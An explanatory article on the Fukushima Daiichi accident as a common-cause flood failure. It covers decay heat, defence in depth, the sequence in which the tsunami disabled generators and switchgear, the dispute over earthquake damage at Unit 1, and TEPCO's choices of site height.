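# Fukushima Daiichi as a common-cause failure beyond the plant's design basis

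## Background: cooling a shut-down reactor, design basis and common-cause failure

In March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast after an earthquake and a tsunami. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and operated the station. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reconstructed the events in a 2015 report. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast at 14:46 on 11 March, and the three operating reactors shut down automatically. The shaking cut the station off from the electricity grid, and diesel generators on the site started as designed. The first tsunami waves arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. The largest came about ten minutes later with a run-up of 14 to 15 m, overtopped the seawalls and flooded the site. The water disabled the cooling pumps on the shore and most of the station's power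 supplies, leaving operators unable to cool the three reactors. Over the next few days the cores melted, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea.

The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people in Japan. By mid-2015 the IAEA had counted no deaths from the radioactive releases, but the authorities had evacuated everyone within 20 km of the plant, and later the residents of other contaminated areas. In May 2026 more than 22,600 people were still evacuees, about 82% of them outside Fukushima Prefecture, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest compensation ruling. In that ruling, on 28 October 2026, the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 residents a little over 63 million yen in total and dismissed their claims against the Japanese state. Japanese authorities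 estimated that decommissioning the plant would take 30 to 40 years.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A reactor produces heat by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Control rods slide into the core to stop fission quickly, as they did in all three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The core still produces heat afterwards because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay, and the rods cannot stop this decay (Touran, 2011). Engineers call this heat decay heat.

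In the first second after shutdown, decay heat is roughly 6 to 7% of the reactor's power before shutdown. It falls to about 2% within the first hour and about 1% within the first day, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. It then declines much more slowly, so it still matters weeks later.

Even these small percentages of a reactor's full output amount to a lot of heat. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,300 MW, the size of those at TEPCO's neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, still produces about 230 MW just after shutdown, 66 MW after an hour and 33 MW after a day. *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013), a TEPCO booklet for the public, states that five hours after shutdown, the decay heat of such a reactor is enough to boil away a tonne of water in a few minutes. The vessel around the core holds about 400 tonnes, so if nothing replaces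 the water, it lasts for hours rather than days. Well before the vessel is dry, the water level drops below the top of the fuel. The exposed metal then heats up and reacts with steam to form hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts.

### What the cooling needs

All six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were boiling-water reactors, in which water boils in the core at about 70 times atmospheric pressure and the steam drives a turbine. Cold seawater then condenses the steam, and pumps return the water to the core. When a shutdown closes off the path to the turbine, the plant has to cool the core by other means, in stages.

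Fresh water must first enter the reactor against high pressure. In Units 2 to 6, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam could do this, using batteries only for its controls. Operators then lower the pressure by opening relief valves, which require battery power and compressed nitrogen. At low pressure, electric pumps can inject more water. Finally, a separate circuit, also driven by electric pumps, carries the heat through a heat exchanger to the sea.

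Cooling a shut-down reactor requires electricity in two forms. Alternating current (AC), from the grid or from the diesel generators, drives the large pumps. Direct current (DC), from batteries, runs instruments, valves and controls. Many of the cooling systems needed AC power to operate, and according to the IAEA all of them needed DC power for control. Both kinds of current reach the equipment through switchgear, the panels and circuit breakers that distribute power, so a working generator cannot run the pumps if the switchgear between them is flooded.

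A station blackout is the loss of all AC power, from both the grid and the plant's own generators. Fukushima Daiichi had provisions to withstand one for eight hours, a period that depended on its batteries.

The heat also needs a final destination, called the ultimate heat sink. At Fukushima Daiichi this was the sea, and pumps on the shoreline supplied the seawater. The plant also had temporary substitutes, which gave operators time to restore power and seawater cooling. In Unit 1, two isolation condensers passed steam from the reactor through tubes in tanks of cold water, which boiled off into the atmosphere. The tanks held enough water for eight hours without refilling. The steam-driven pumps in the other units discharged their steam into a pool inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and were designed to run for at least four hours.

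### The layout of the plant

The station had two groups of buildings, with Units 1 to 4 in the south and Units 5 and 6 in the north. On the afternoon of the earthquake, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running at full power, and Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for refuelling and inspection. The difference mattered because workers had moved all of Unit 4's fuel from the reactor to a storage pool, and the fuel in the cores of Units 5 and 6 had been cooling long enough to give off relatively little decay heat.

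Heights at the plant are heights above the Onahama Port datum, or OP, a reference level 0.727 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. The site had three main ground levels:

- OP +4 m: the strip along the seafront, where the seawater pumps stood in the open.
- OP +10 m: the ground around the reactor and turbine buildings of Units 1 to 4.
- OP +13 m: the ground around the main buildings of Units 5 and 6.

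The natural terrain had been much higher, at about 30 to 35 m, and TEPCO cut it down mainly to make seawater cooling cheaper, according to the safety volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. Much of the electrical equipment was on the lower floors of the buildings, and some of it was in basements, where water could reach it below ground level.

### Design basis and defence in depth

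Nobody can build a plant to withstand every conceivable event, so designers decide in advance which events it must withstand. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safety glossary defines the design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, such that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. The loss of grid power at Fukushima Daiichi, for example, was within the design basis. The designers had planned for this possibility by providing diesel generators, and the generators started.

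An event is beyond the design basis when it is more severe than the equipment was designed to withstand. The tsunami was such an event. TEPCO had completed measures against a wave of 6.1 m, but the flood around Units 1 to 4 reached 11.5 to 15.5 m.

Designers undertake to show that equipment will work in conditions up to the design basis. Beyond that limit, equipment may still work, depending on how much margin it has, which can differ greatly between hazards at the same plant. The shaking on 11 March was also stronger than the designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign that it had caused notable damage to safety equipment. The agency explains that Japanese engineers had designed conservatively against earthquakes, which left a margin above the stated limit, but that the plant had no comparable margin against flooding.

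Nuclear plants use successive layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that if one layer fails another can still hold. The layers are needed because designers may be wrong about the hazard, and because machines and people fail even when designers are right. The usual scheme has five levels, shown here with examples from Fukushima Daiichi.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
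| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Sound construction and a steady supply of grid power |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Sensors that trigger a shutdown when the ground shakes |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency diesel generators and core-cooling systems |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Vents that relieve pressure in the containment |
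| 5 | Limit the harm from a release of radioactive material | Emergency centres and the evacuation of residents |

The value of the scheme depends on the levels being independent. The IAEA treats "independent effectiveness of the different levels" as a necessary element of defence in depth. If the cause that defeats level 1 also defeats levels 2 and 3, the plant has fewer layers than the table suggests. Something close to this happened in the flood. In the IAEA's assessment, the water challenged the first three levels simultaneously and deprived operators of the power and instruments they needed for level 4.

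The agency concluded that the concept remains valid and that the fault lay in how the plant had applied it. Events in the hours before and after the wave give this view some support. The designers had taken earthquakes seriously, and when this one cut the grid connection, on-site power took over and the safety systems at level 3 worked.

### Redundancy, diversity, separation and common-cause failure

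Designers have three main ways of keeping a single fault from disabling a safety function. The simplest is redundancy, which means having several copies of a component so that the function survives if one fails. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers. Both started after the earthquake, and together they cooled the reactor so fast that the operators stopped them to protect the vessel from thermal stress. The operators then used only one, so a fault confined to the other would not have affected cooling. Redundancy gives much less protection against a cause that affects every copy, and both condensers had valves that depended on electrical power.

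Diversity means making redundant systems work in different ways. The IAEA lists several respects in which two systems can differ, including their working principles, manufacturers and design teams. The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators. Ten were cooled by seawater and three, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, by air. The loss of the seawater pumps therefore did not directly stop the air-cooled generators. But systems that differ in one respect may still be alike in another, and both types of generator needed switchgear.

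Separation means placing redundant equipment apart, so that a fire or flood in one place does not reach all of it. Unit 6's air-cooled generator, in a separate building on higher ground, was the only emergency generator on the site that kept running through the flood. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), it survived because it was air-cooled and above the water. Diversity and separation were both necessary, because a water-cooled generator in the same position would have lost its cooling and an air-cooled one in a flooded room would have been under water. Horizontal distance alone would not have been enough, since two rooms at opposite ends of a site can be at the same height above the sea.

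These measures are meant to prevent common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause, so their failures are not independent. At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood disabled the seawater pumps, the emergency power supply and most of the DC power. The components need not fail in the same way. When they do, as when a manufacturing defect makes every valve of one model stick, the IAEA uses the narrower term common-mode failure. In the flood, some generators lost their cooling water, others lost their electrical connections, and batteries were themselves flooded. A reviewer who looked only for identical parts with identical weaknesses could have missed their shared vulnerability to flooding.

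Such a connection can also stay hidden for a long time. According to the glossary, a failure in a backup system may not show until the system is tested or needed. An ordinary test of a diesel generator shows whether it starts and delivers power, but not whether it would still do so with seawater in the building, no matter how many generators pass or how often.

The station had redundant equipment with some diversity and separation, and these protections worked for about 50 minutes after the earthquake. But nearly all of the equipment was safe only if the sea stayed below a certain height. How can a designer or reviewer tell, before an accident, whether many barriers depend on one assumption?

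## Establishing what the flood disabled, and in what order

To show that one cause disabled many components, investigators need to know where each component was, whether water reached it and when the component stopped working. At Fukushima Daiichi, most of the evidence about location and flooding came from inspections of the flooded buildings, and much of the evidence about timing came from automatic recorders. This evidence indicates that the flood caused nearly all the failures after 15:36. The cause is disputed at Unit 1, where a parliamentary commission argued that the earthquake may have caused some of the damage before the water arrived.

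The earthquake had cut off the grid. Seven lines supplied the station, but they had little independence from one another. The IAEA notes that six of them ran to the same substation and that up to four shared the same pylons. One line was out of service for maintenance. The shaking damaged breakers, caused electrical arcs at pylons and brought down a pylon that carried both lines to Units 5 and 6. Of the 13 diesel generators, 4A was out for inspection, and the other 12 started.

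### Where the equipment stood

The table below lists the emergency power equipment by unit, following the IAEA's inventory. The floor heights come from TEPCO's 2017 study, *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*. The switchgear listed is the 6.9 kV equipment, which carried power from the generators to the large pumps and the lower-voltage panels.

| Unit | Diesel generators | 6.9 kV switchgear | Batteries and DC panels |
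|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1A and 1B: turbine building basement (OP +1.9 m); flooded | Turbine building ground floor (OP +10.2 m); flooded | Basement; flooded, DC power lost |
| 2 | 2A: turbine building basement (OP +1.9 m); flooded. 2B, air-cooled: ground floor of the common pool building; dry, but cut off | Basements of both buildings; flooded | Basement; flooded, DC power lost |
| 3 | 3A and 3B: turbine building basement (OP +1.9 m); flooded | Turbine building basement; flooded | Mezzanine above the basement; dry, worked until drained |
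| 4 | 4A: turbine building basement; under inspection, flooded. 4B, air-cooled: ground floor of the common pool building; dry, but cut off | Flooded, including the panels for 4B in the basement below it | Basement; flooded, DC power lost |
| 5 | 5A and 5B: turbine building basement (OP +4.9 m); no water marks in their room, but both stopped | Turbine building basement; flooded | Panels on the mezzanine, batteries in the basement; worked |
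| 6 | 6A and a third machine for a high-pressure spray pump: basement of the reactor building annex; both stopped. 6B, air-cooled: ground floor of its own building; worked | Three panels in the reactor building worked; the rest flooded | Panels on the mezzanine, batteries in the basement; worked |

The wave disabled the seawater pumps of all six units, which stood on the seafront strip at OP +4 m, by submerging their electric motors. Floating debris also struck the pumps, and seawater got into the motor bearing oil. The mechanical damage was limited, since the IAEA found the pumps still in place, apart from a few that workers had removed for inspection.

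The loss of switchgear limited the plant's power supply more than the loss of generators did. Water reached every 6.9 kV panel on the site except the three in Unit 6's reactor building. According to the IAEA, the panels in Units 1 to 5 could not have powered equipment even if the grid had come back or a generator had kept running. Most of the 480 V panels were damaged too, which left few places where workers could later connect a portable supply. The plant therefore had less redundancy than its number of generators suggested. Eight generators served Units 1 to 4, but all eight fed switchgear in a basement or, at Unit 1, just inside a ground-floor entrance.

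Unit 3 kept its battery power because its batteries and DC panels were about half a storey higher than those in Units 1, 2 and 4. They were on a mezzanine that stayed dry, while the other three units had theirs on the basement floor. A chapter of the US National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) puts the loss of DC power in Units 1 and 2 at about 15:46, an hour after the earthquake. Unit 3 had DC power for about 36 hours, until its batteries ran down in the early morning of 13 March. Its control room kept emergency lighting and some of its instruments, while those of Units 1 and 2 went dark. The IAEA also attributes the survival of DC power in Units 5 and 6 to height, though this fits their panels better than their batteries, which the IAEA places on the basement floor.

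### TEPCO's comparison of distance and time

By 2012 TEPCO had argued that the tsunami caused the blackout. The emergency generators had run normally after the earthquake, then failed within a few minutes of one another. No aftershock coincided with the failures, but the wave arrived at about the same time. Some experts were not convinced, and in August 2016 a technical committee of Niigata Prefecture, where TEPCO has another nuclear plant, still considered the matter insufficiently investigated because nobody had clarified how the water reached each piece of equipment.

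TEPCO tested whether water caused the failures by checking whether equipment further along the water's path failed later. Its engineers used the drawings to measure the distance from the seaside road in front of Units 1 to 4, at OP +10 m, to the opening where water had entered each building. They then added the shortest route from that opening to the equipment, counting differences in height as extra or reduced distance. The seawater pumps were on the sea side of the road, so their distances were negative. Because the largest wave had come in almost head-on, TEPCO assumed that it reached the whole site at about the same time.

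The failure times came from alarm printouts, process computers and transient recorders, which store electrical readings around a disturbance. Only the clocks that timestamped alarms at Units 2 and 5 were synchronized to a reference time signal. TEPCO aligned the other units' records by the moment of automatic shutdown, which every unit had recorded. It had to leave out Unit 4 because workers were replacing that unit's computer and recorder during the maintenance outage.

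The seawater pumps failed first, followed by the generators and switchgear, and equipment farther along the water's path generally failed later. Earthquake damage would not explain this order. The test is rough, though, because TEPCO plotted fewer than twenty items, judged the trend by eye and did not calculate its strength. Unit 1's equipment failed earlier than its distance suggested, and Unit 2's fitted the trend poorly. TEPCO explained these exceptions only after seeing them, and it had an interest in the answer. The study's detailed examination of each generator's voltage and current in its last seconds of operation is more persuasive.

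TEPCO considered three ways in which water could have stopped the supply, and each would leave a different electrical trace:

- A fault on a busbar, one of the conductors inside the switchgear that feed the outgoing circuits. If water short-circuits it, the generator briefly delivers a very large current before its circuit breaker opens, and the record has a spike.
- Activation of the lockout relay, a protective device that disconnects and stops a generator when it detects a problem in the engine or the electrical side. Seawater can also activate it by bridging its contacts. The breaker opens and the current stops, with no spike.
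- A fault in the generator's control system. The machine stops producing power while its breaker is still closed, so the voltage disappears before the breaker opens.

The recorded sequence ran as follows.

| Time on 11 March | What happened | Probable route |
|---|---|---|
| Between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59 | One of Unit 1's two emergency switchgear panels, 1C, lost voltage | Water on a relay contact |
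| From about 15:36:20 | Currents rose in generators of Units 2, 3 and 5 | Flooded seawater pumps drew more power |
| After 15:36:59 | Unit 1's other panel, 1D, and generators 1A and 1B failed at an unrecorded moment | Flooding of the turbine building |
| About 15:37:00 | Breakers of seawater pumps opened in Units 2 and 5 | Overloaded pump motors |
| About 15:37:40 | Generator 2A lost | Loss of its cooling pump |
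| About 15:38:40 | Generator 3A lost | Seawater in the engine, through the air intake |
| About 15:39:30 | Generator 3B lost | Cooling pump or wet control panel |
| About 15:40:00 | Generators 5A and 5B lost | Cooling pump or wet control panel |
| About 15:40:40 | Generator 2B disconnected | Fault in flooded switchgear |

Four minutes and twenty seconds passed between the first rise in current and the disconnection of 2B. The National Research Council's summary timeline puts the loss of AC power in Unit 3 at about 15:37, roughly two minutes earlier than TEPCO's recorder data. This difference affects any argument that depends on the order of events within those minutes, but not the conclusion about the cause.

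### How the water stopped each generator

Generator 2A probably failed because it lost the pump that supplied its cooling water, which was some distance away. There is no record from that pump, but it stood in the same area as another pump whose breaker opened at about 15:37:00. When 2A's cooling pump fails, low pressure in the line activates the generator's lockout relay after 60 seconds. If the pump failed between 15:36:20, when the current started to rise, and 15:37:00, the relay would have acted between 15:37:20 and 15:38:00. The generator's breaker opened at about 15:37:40, within that range. TEPCO could not rule out that water on the control panel's terminals activated the relay instead. But 2A failed earlier than its distance from the building's entrance would suggest, which fits the loss of the pump better.

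The same calculation does not work for 3B or for the two machines of Unit 5. Their records also look like a lockout, with no spike and the breaker opening as the power disappears. The delay built into the relay was 10 seconds in Unit 3 and 60 seconds in Unit 5. If their cooling lines had lost pressure at about 15:37:00, 3B should have stopped at about 15:37:10 and the Unit 5 machines at about 15:38:00. All three ran for at least two minutes longer than that. TEPCO suggested that the pumps might have failed later than it had assumed, or that the weight of the tsunami water kept up the pressure in the lines, but it could not establish either. The alternative explanation is seawater on the terminals of the control panels.

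A generator can stop even if its room stays dry, as happened at Unit 5. Inspectors found no water marks where generators 5A and 5B stood. They found marks on a slightly lower level, around the cable openings in the wall of the electrical equipment room, which held some of the generators' control panels. They concluded that the sea had come in through underground cable ducts. A watertight door on the generator room would not have blocked this route.

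Generator 3A failed in a way that none of the others did. Its voltage and current dropped to zero at about 15:38:40, but its breaker opened only at 15:39:24, so the machine itself had stopped. TEPCO offered a possible scenario in which seawater entered the engine through the intake silencer, a muffler on the pipe that draws in air for combustion. Seawater in the cylinders would have disrupted combustion and slowed the engine until it stopped. The silencer of 3A was low on the side facing the sea, while that of 3B was higher and side walls enclosed those of Unit 5. The scenario is plausible, but the sharp drop in the record does not quite fit an engine that slows gradually, and the exact cause of the failure remains unknown.

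At Unit 1, water entered the turbine building early because a door was open. The building had a large entrance for heavy components, with a protection door and a shutter. Workers had opened the protection door for a scheduled job that day and left it open when they evacuated after the earthquake. The wave and its debris then broke the shutter, which stood close in front of the switchgear. TEPCO thinks a closed door might have limited the flooding somewhat. The same inflow reached the basement power supply of Unit 1's transient recorder, so the data for this unit end at 15:36:59.

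TEPCO could not determine whether failed pumps or wet terminals stopped generators 3B, 5A and 5B. It had no record of when the Unit 1 generators failed, and no information on the timing at Unit 4. These gaps concern how the water disabled the equipment. In every case with usable records, TEPCO found at least one route for the water that fitted them, and the routes differed so much that no single repair would have closed them all.

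### The air-cooled generators

TEPCO installed the three air-cooled generators, 2B, 4B and 6B, in the 1990s as part of its preparations for severe accidents. It chose air cooling because, according to the IAEA, the seawater system that cooled the existing generators had no spare capacity. All three stood on ground floors rather than in basements. They therefore differed from the other generators in both cooling and position, but the IAEA found that nobody had introduced these differences systematically or checked what the air-cooled generators still had in common with the others.

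Generator 2B stopped supplying power because its switchgear got wet. Its current spiked at about 15:40:40, a sign of an electrical fault, and its breaker opened. The generator's voltage dipped briefly, then recovered and stayed normal for some time. The generator was still running and able to produce power, but nothing could receive it. TEPCO places the fault in one of two switchgear panels between the generator and Unit 2's equipment, one in the basement beneath the generator and the other in the basement of the turbine building. Water would have had to pass an internal door to reach the panel in the turbine building, which may explain why 2B lasted three minutes longer than 2A.

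Generator 4B stood on the same ground floor as 2B and also stayed dry. Its switchgear, like 2B's, was in the flooded basement, which the IAEA gives as the reason 4B could not supply power. Unit 4 had no other generator available, because 4A was under inspection. Without records from Unit 4, nobody can say exactly when 4B lost its connection or how long its engine ran.

Only generator 6B still had a complete electrical path to the equipment it powered. The generator had stayed dry, and *Discussion on Station Blackout* (Okamoto, 2012) notes that the emergency switchgear inside Unit 6's reactor building was also undamaged. Okamoto, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tokyo, classifies the event at Unit 6 as a loss of the heat sink with power still available, which is much milder than a blackout. The seawater pumps had failed there as elsewhere, but the operators could still monitor the reactor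 and use its electrical systems while they restored cooling.

The same generator also saved Unit 5, which had lost all its own AC power. Workers completed a connection from Unit 6 at 05:00 on 12 March, more than 13 hours after the flood, according to the National Research Council. The materials were in place before the earthquake. Unit 5 could go that long without AC power because its fuel gave off little decay heat and its DC supply had survived. Units 1 to 4 also had electrical links to one another, but these were of no use because none of the four had power to share.

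### The case that the earthquake damaged Unit 1 first

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, NAIIC, in December 2011. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), NAIIC accused TEPCO of naming the tsunami as the cause too quickly. It suspected that TEPCO preferred this explanation because it could present the wave as unforeseeable. TEPCO could hardly say the same of an earthquake, and it had not finished reinforcing Units 1 to 3 to newer seismic guidelines. NAIIC also noted that most of the relevant equipment was inside containments that no one could enter, and it asked for a third party to investigate further.

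NAIIC does not word its conclusion quite consistently. In the heading paragraph, it describes a "possibility" that the earthquake damaged safety equipment and caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1. In the text below, it concludes that the earthquake did contribute to the damage there. Its evidence supports the cautious version better.

NAIIC argued from the timing that generator 1A failed before the tsunami reached the site. An operator testified that 1A failed before 1B, by two or three minutes at most, and the records put the loss of 1B at 15:37, so NAIIC inferred that 1A stopped at 15:35 or 15:36. The second wave reached a gauge 1.5 km offshore at about 15:35, and earlier investigations had treated that as its arrival time at the plant. NAIIC estimated that the wave reached the sea near Unit 4 only at about 15:37 and needed more time to climb onto the site. NAIIC suggested that the shaking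 had damaged the power system in a way that made it overheat and fail later.

This was a reasonable objection to the accounts then available, which had confused the tsunami's arrival time at the gauge with its arrival time at the plant. But in April 2013 TEPCO discovered that Unit 1's transient recorder had also stored one reading per minute until it failed. TEPCO's *Impacts of the earthquake on Unit-1*, a reply to NAIIC, uses these readings. So does *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the regulator Japan created after the accident. The Authority's analysis comes closest to the outside review NAIIC had wanted.

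According to the new readings, generator 1A had not stopped before 15:36:59, when its voltage was still about 6,950 V. The switchgear panel it fed, 1C, had lost its voltage at some point in the preceding minute. Generator 1B and its panel, 1D, were still working. The operator was therefore right that supply A was lost before supply B, but the panel had failed, not the generator. The Nuclear Regulation Authority then estimated when the wave arrived. It corrected the gauge's clock, which ran 4 to 10 seconds fast, calculated the wave's speed from the depth of the water, and compared the result with photographs of the wave reaching the site. It found that the ground around the turbine buildings flooded between 15:36:24 and 15:36:41.

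These times fit the tsunami but do not alone rule out other causes, since panel 1C could have failed as early as 15:35:59, about 25 seconds before the earliest estimate for the flooding. The Authority therefore inspected the panel on site in 2014. The water there had been about 1.0 m deep, and a contact in the circuit that opens generator 1A's breaker was at a height of about 0.7 m, behind the panel's front door. A second contact in this circuit had already closed when the turbine tripped at the earthquake, so seawater across the first contact would have been enough to complete the circuit and disconnect the generator. The Authority built a model of the terminals, put it in seawater and confirmed that current flowed.

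The inspection also examined the order in which the two supplies failed. NAIIC had argued that panel 1D stood closer to the entrance than 1C and at about the same height, so water should have disabled both together. The Authority found that NAIIC had mistaken another cabinet for 1D, which actually stood behind that cabinet, further from the entrance and sheltered by a lavatory and other structures. The corresponding contacts in 1D were also higher, at 1.0 m or more, while the water had risen to only about 0.9 m. How 1D failed is less certain. The Authority thinks the water eventually reached its busbar, but TEPCO said in a 2017 study that the busbars stayed dry.

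The Authority concluded that the shaking had made the "tripped" signs on two panel 1C relays drop without the relays acting. The signs, one for excessive current and one for a fault to earth, had seemed at first to favour NAIIC because either could mean damaged conductors. However, the Authority found no burns or broken parts inside the cabinets, and its measurements showed that the conductors were still insulated from one another. Other relays that should have reacted to the same faults had not. The aftershocks were also too weak to be a likely cause. Near the plant, those between 15:30 and the failure reached at most intensity 2 on the Japanese scale, and the emergency supply had just run for 50 minutes after the main earthquake.

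A working group of the Science Council of Japan reached the same conclusion in *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), which carries a notice that it is not the Council's official opinion. The report puts the wave's arrival at Unit 1 at about 15:36:47 and the loss of supply A about ten seconds later. The time given for the loss is more exact than the data allow, because with one reading per minute it could have happened at any point in the minute before 15:36:59.

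The IAEA found that the earthquake did no notable damage to safety equipment anywhere at the station, including the generators, the batteries and the on-site power distribution. Even if NAIIC had been right about generator 1A, the earthquake would have disabled only one of two redundant supplies in one unit. Generator 1B was still running when the water arrived, as were all the generators in Units 2, 3 and 5 for which records exist.

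### The possible leak in Unit 1

NAIIC also suspected that the shaking had cracked a pipe. Its reasons were that contractors had seen water on the fourth floor of the reactor building just after the earthquake, operators had worried about a leak when the pressure fell quickly, and no operator in charge of Unit 1 had heard the relief valves open. JNES, a Japanese safety organisation, had calculated that a hole of less than 0.3 cm² would hardly show in the reactor's pressure and water level. NAIIC added that such a leak could drain tens of tonnes of coolant in about ten hours.

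The Nuclear Regulation Authority accepted that a very small leak could have gone unnoticed but disputed its size. It calculated from the containment pressure before the wave that any leak must have stayed within the rate permitted in normal operation. At that rate, the reactor would have lost at most 2.3 tonnes of its roughly 205 m³ of coolant in ten hours. Such a loss could not have damaged the core if power and the other safety functions had been available. Operators also worked inside the reactor building from 18:30 until about 20:00 that evening, which they could hardly have done if much steam had been escaping.

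TEPCO argued that the signs NAIIC cited could not all have come from the same event. If the relief valves had not opened and the hole was as small as 0.3 cm², the reactor pressure would have risen far above 12 MPa by 17:00, enough to threaten the vessel. If the hole had been large enough to prevent this, the pressure would have fallen well below the 6.9 MPa that operators measured at 20:07. The measured pressure is consistent with valves that opened and closed normally. Before the wave, the isolation condensers had kept the pressure too low for the valves to open, so the valves had made no sound.

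Both TEPCO and the Authority traced the water on the fourth floor to the spent fuel pool on the floor above. The earthquake made the pool slosh over into a ventilation duct, and the water escaped from a chamber meant to collect such overflow. TEPCO could not confirm this by examining the chamber, which was destroyed, perhaps by the later hydrogen explosion.

NAIIC's interviews with the operators are still closed. The Authority asked to see them, but the National Diet Library, which holds them, refused. The Authority therefore postponed its examination of why the operators had shut down the isolation condensers eleven minutes after they started. TEPCO says the reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed. Operators told NAIIC that they wanted to check for a leak. Both explanations may be true, and TEPCO's reply to NAIIC mentions both.

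### Which kind of power Unit 1 lost first

There is also disagreement about the order in which Unit 1 lost AC and DC power. The order matters because the isolation condensers were the unit's best means of cooling without AC power. Their pipes had isolation valves designed to close if a pipe broke. The circuits that detected a break ran on DC power. If they lost it, they could no longer detect a break, so they signaled the valves to close. But the valves inside the containment needed AC power to move, those outside needed DC power, and any valve that had lost its supply stayed where it was.

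The condenser valves could therefore end up open, closed or partly closed, depending on which circuits failed first. This affects whether the operators could have restarted the condenser they had been using, which they stopped at 15:34, about two minutes before the water came. NAIIC saw no possible scenario in which AC power outlasted DC power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority found that such a scenario was possible and consistent with the state of the valves and the pattern of flooding, but could not confirm that it had happened. The National Research Council puts the loss of AC power about nine minutes before the loss of DC power. However, those times are for the unit as a whole, while the valves depended on individual circuits, and no recorder captured when each circuit failed. The Authority could not determine whether the valves inside the containment were open or closed for the condenser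 the operators had been using.

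## Choosing the height of the site and its sea defences

Most of the equipment that failed at Fukushima Daiichi stood too low, and TEPCO had set the main heights in the 1960s. TEPCO could raise a pump or seal a door later, but it could not lift a reactor building. The choice of ground level is therefore the hardest flooding decision to reverse.

### Why TEPCO cut down the bluff

The site was a coastal terrace that ended in near-vertical cliffs. TEPCO removed more than 20 m of soil and rock over a large area to lower the ground at Units 1 to 4 to OP +10 m.

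Geology partly explains the height of the site. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), the upper rock was sandstone that crumbled easily, and the layer firm enough to carry a reactor was mudstone at OP −4 m. With the foundation of Unit 1 at that depth, the entrance to the reactor building was at about +10 m, so ground at that level suited the design. TEPCO also cites a 1971 civil engineering journal article, according to which the planners calculated that the total cost of clearing the site, digging down to bedrock and cutting the access roads was lowest at around +10 m.

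Low ground also made the pumps that feed seawater to the condensers cheaper to run. In 1969 Hiroshi Kaburaki, then deputy head of TEPCO's construction office at the plant, wrote that the company had compared construction costs with the cost of running these pumps, as Grist reported after the accident. A former insider told Japan Press Weekly, a news service linked to the Japanese Communist Party, that Unit 1 alone needed 25 tonnes of seawater a second. Lifting that much water another 10 m takes about 2.5 MW before pump losses, or roughly half a per cent of the unit's 460 MW electrical output. TEPCO would have given up that small share of output for decades.

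Access to the sea also mattered. The blog page *Construction Design* (2011), which reproduces press reports, quotes a TEPCO manager named Toyoda on the 500-tonne reactor vessels, which were to arrive by boat.

The engineers considered tsunamis. A former employee told TEPCO's investigators that the 1960 tsunami from Chile was the largest they knew of on that stretch of coast. It had raised the sea at Onahama, 50 km to the south, to OP +3.122 m. They did not expect the straight shore to amplify a tsunami much, and they believed that earthquakes south of Sendai were small, so they thought OP +4 m was high enough for the seafront strip where the pumps stood.

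The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) attributes both ground levels to the 3.1 m tsunami estimate. This is fair for the pumps, which had less than 0.9 m to spare. For the main buildings, the 1971 article suggests that bedrock and cost determined the level, and that the tsunami estimate was simply low enough to allow it.

There were good reasons to build higher. According to the IAEA, the tsunami records covered only a few hundred years, and TEPCO added no allowance for rarer events. The precautions against earthquakes also made flooding more dangerous, because they put the diesel generators where floodwater would collect. TEPCO explains that many buildings had deep basements because Japanese rules required them to stand on bedrock, and that designers put the heavy generators on the lowest floor to limit vibration. The generators could not go in the reactor buildings,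 which had to be airtight, because diesel engines need air.

According to *Study says Fukushima disaster was preventable* (2015), a University of Southern California press release, the engineers Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu counted the lowering of the cliffs among TEPCO's errors but considered the height of the generators the fatal one. Leaving the bluff as it was would have kept the generators, switchgear and batteries dry, but it would not have protected the seawater pumps, which TEPCO would still have wanted near the water. The plant's problem would then have been closer to that of Unit 6, which lost its heat sink but still had power.

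### Dry sites and wet sites

The IAEA calls a site dry when everything important to safety stands above the design-basis flood. The flood level must account for anything that may accompany the wave, such as a storm surge, debris or land movement. A builder can make a site dry by choosing high ground or by raising the ground with fill. The fill then counts as safety equipment, so the operator must design and maintain it as such.

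A site is wet when the design-basis flood is higher than the main ground level. Such a site needs permanent barriers, which the operator must design, inspect and maintain as safety equipment. High ground protects a plant without anything to close, test or keep from corroding. A barrier can work too, but everything behind it depends on it, so a breach can become a common cause of failure.

At Fukushima Daiichi, the 1966 design tsunami of 3.122 m was below even the pump strip, so the site was dry. TEPCO recalculated the tsunami by a new method in 2002 and got 5.7 m, and in 2009 it got 6.1 m. These levels would put the pump strip under 1.7 m and 2.1 m of water respectively. Because the pumps were important to safety, the site was no longer dry by the IAEA's definition, although the main buildings were still well above the water.

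TEPCO responded in 2002 by raising pumps by 200 mm and sealing openings in buildings. Raising them so little makes sense only if the vulnerable motors were already well above the ground. The IAEA could not establish whether TEPCO had raised whole pumps or only motors, and it found no details showing that the work protected all the related electrical and control equipment.

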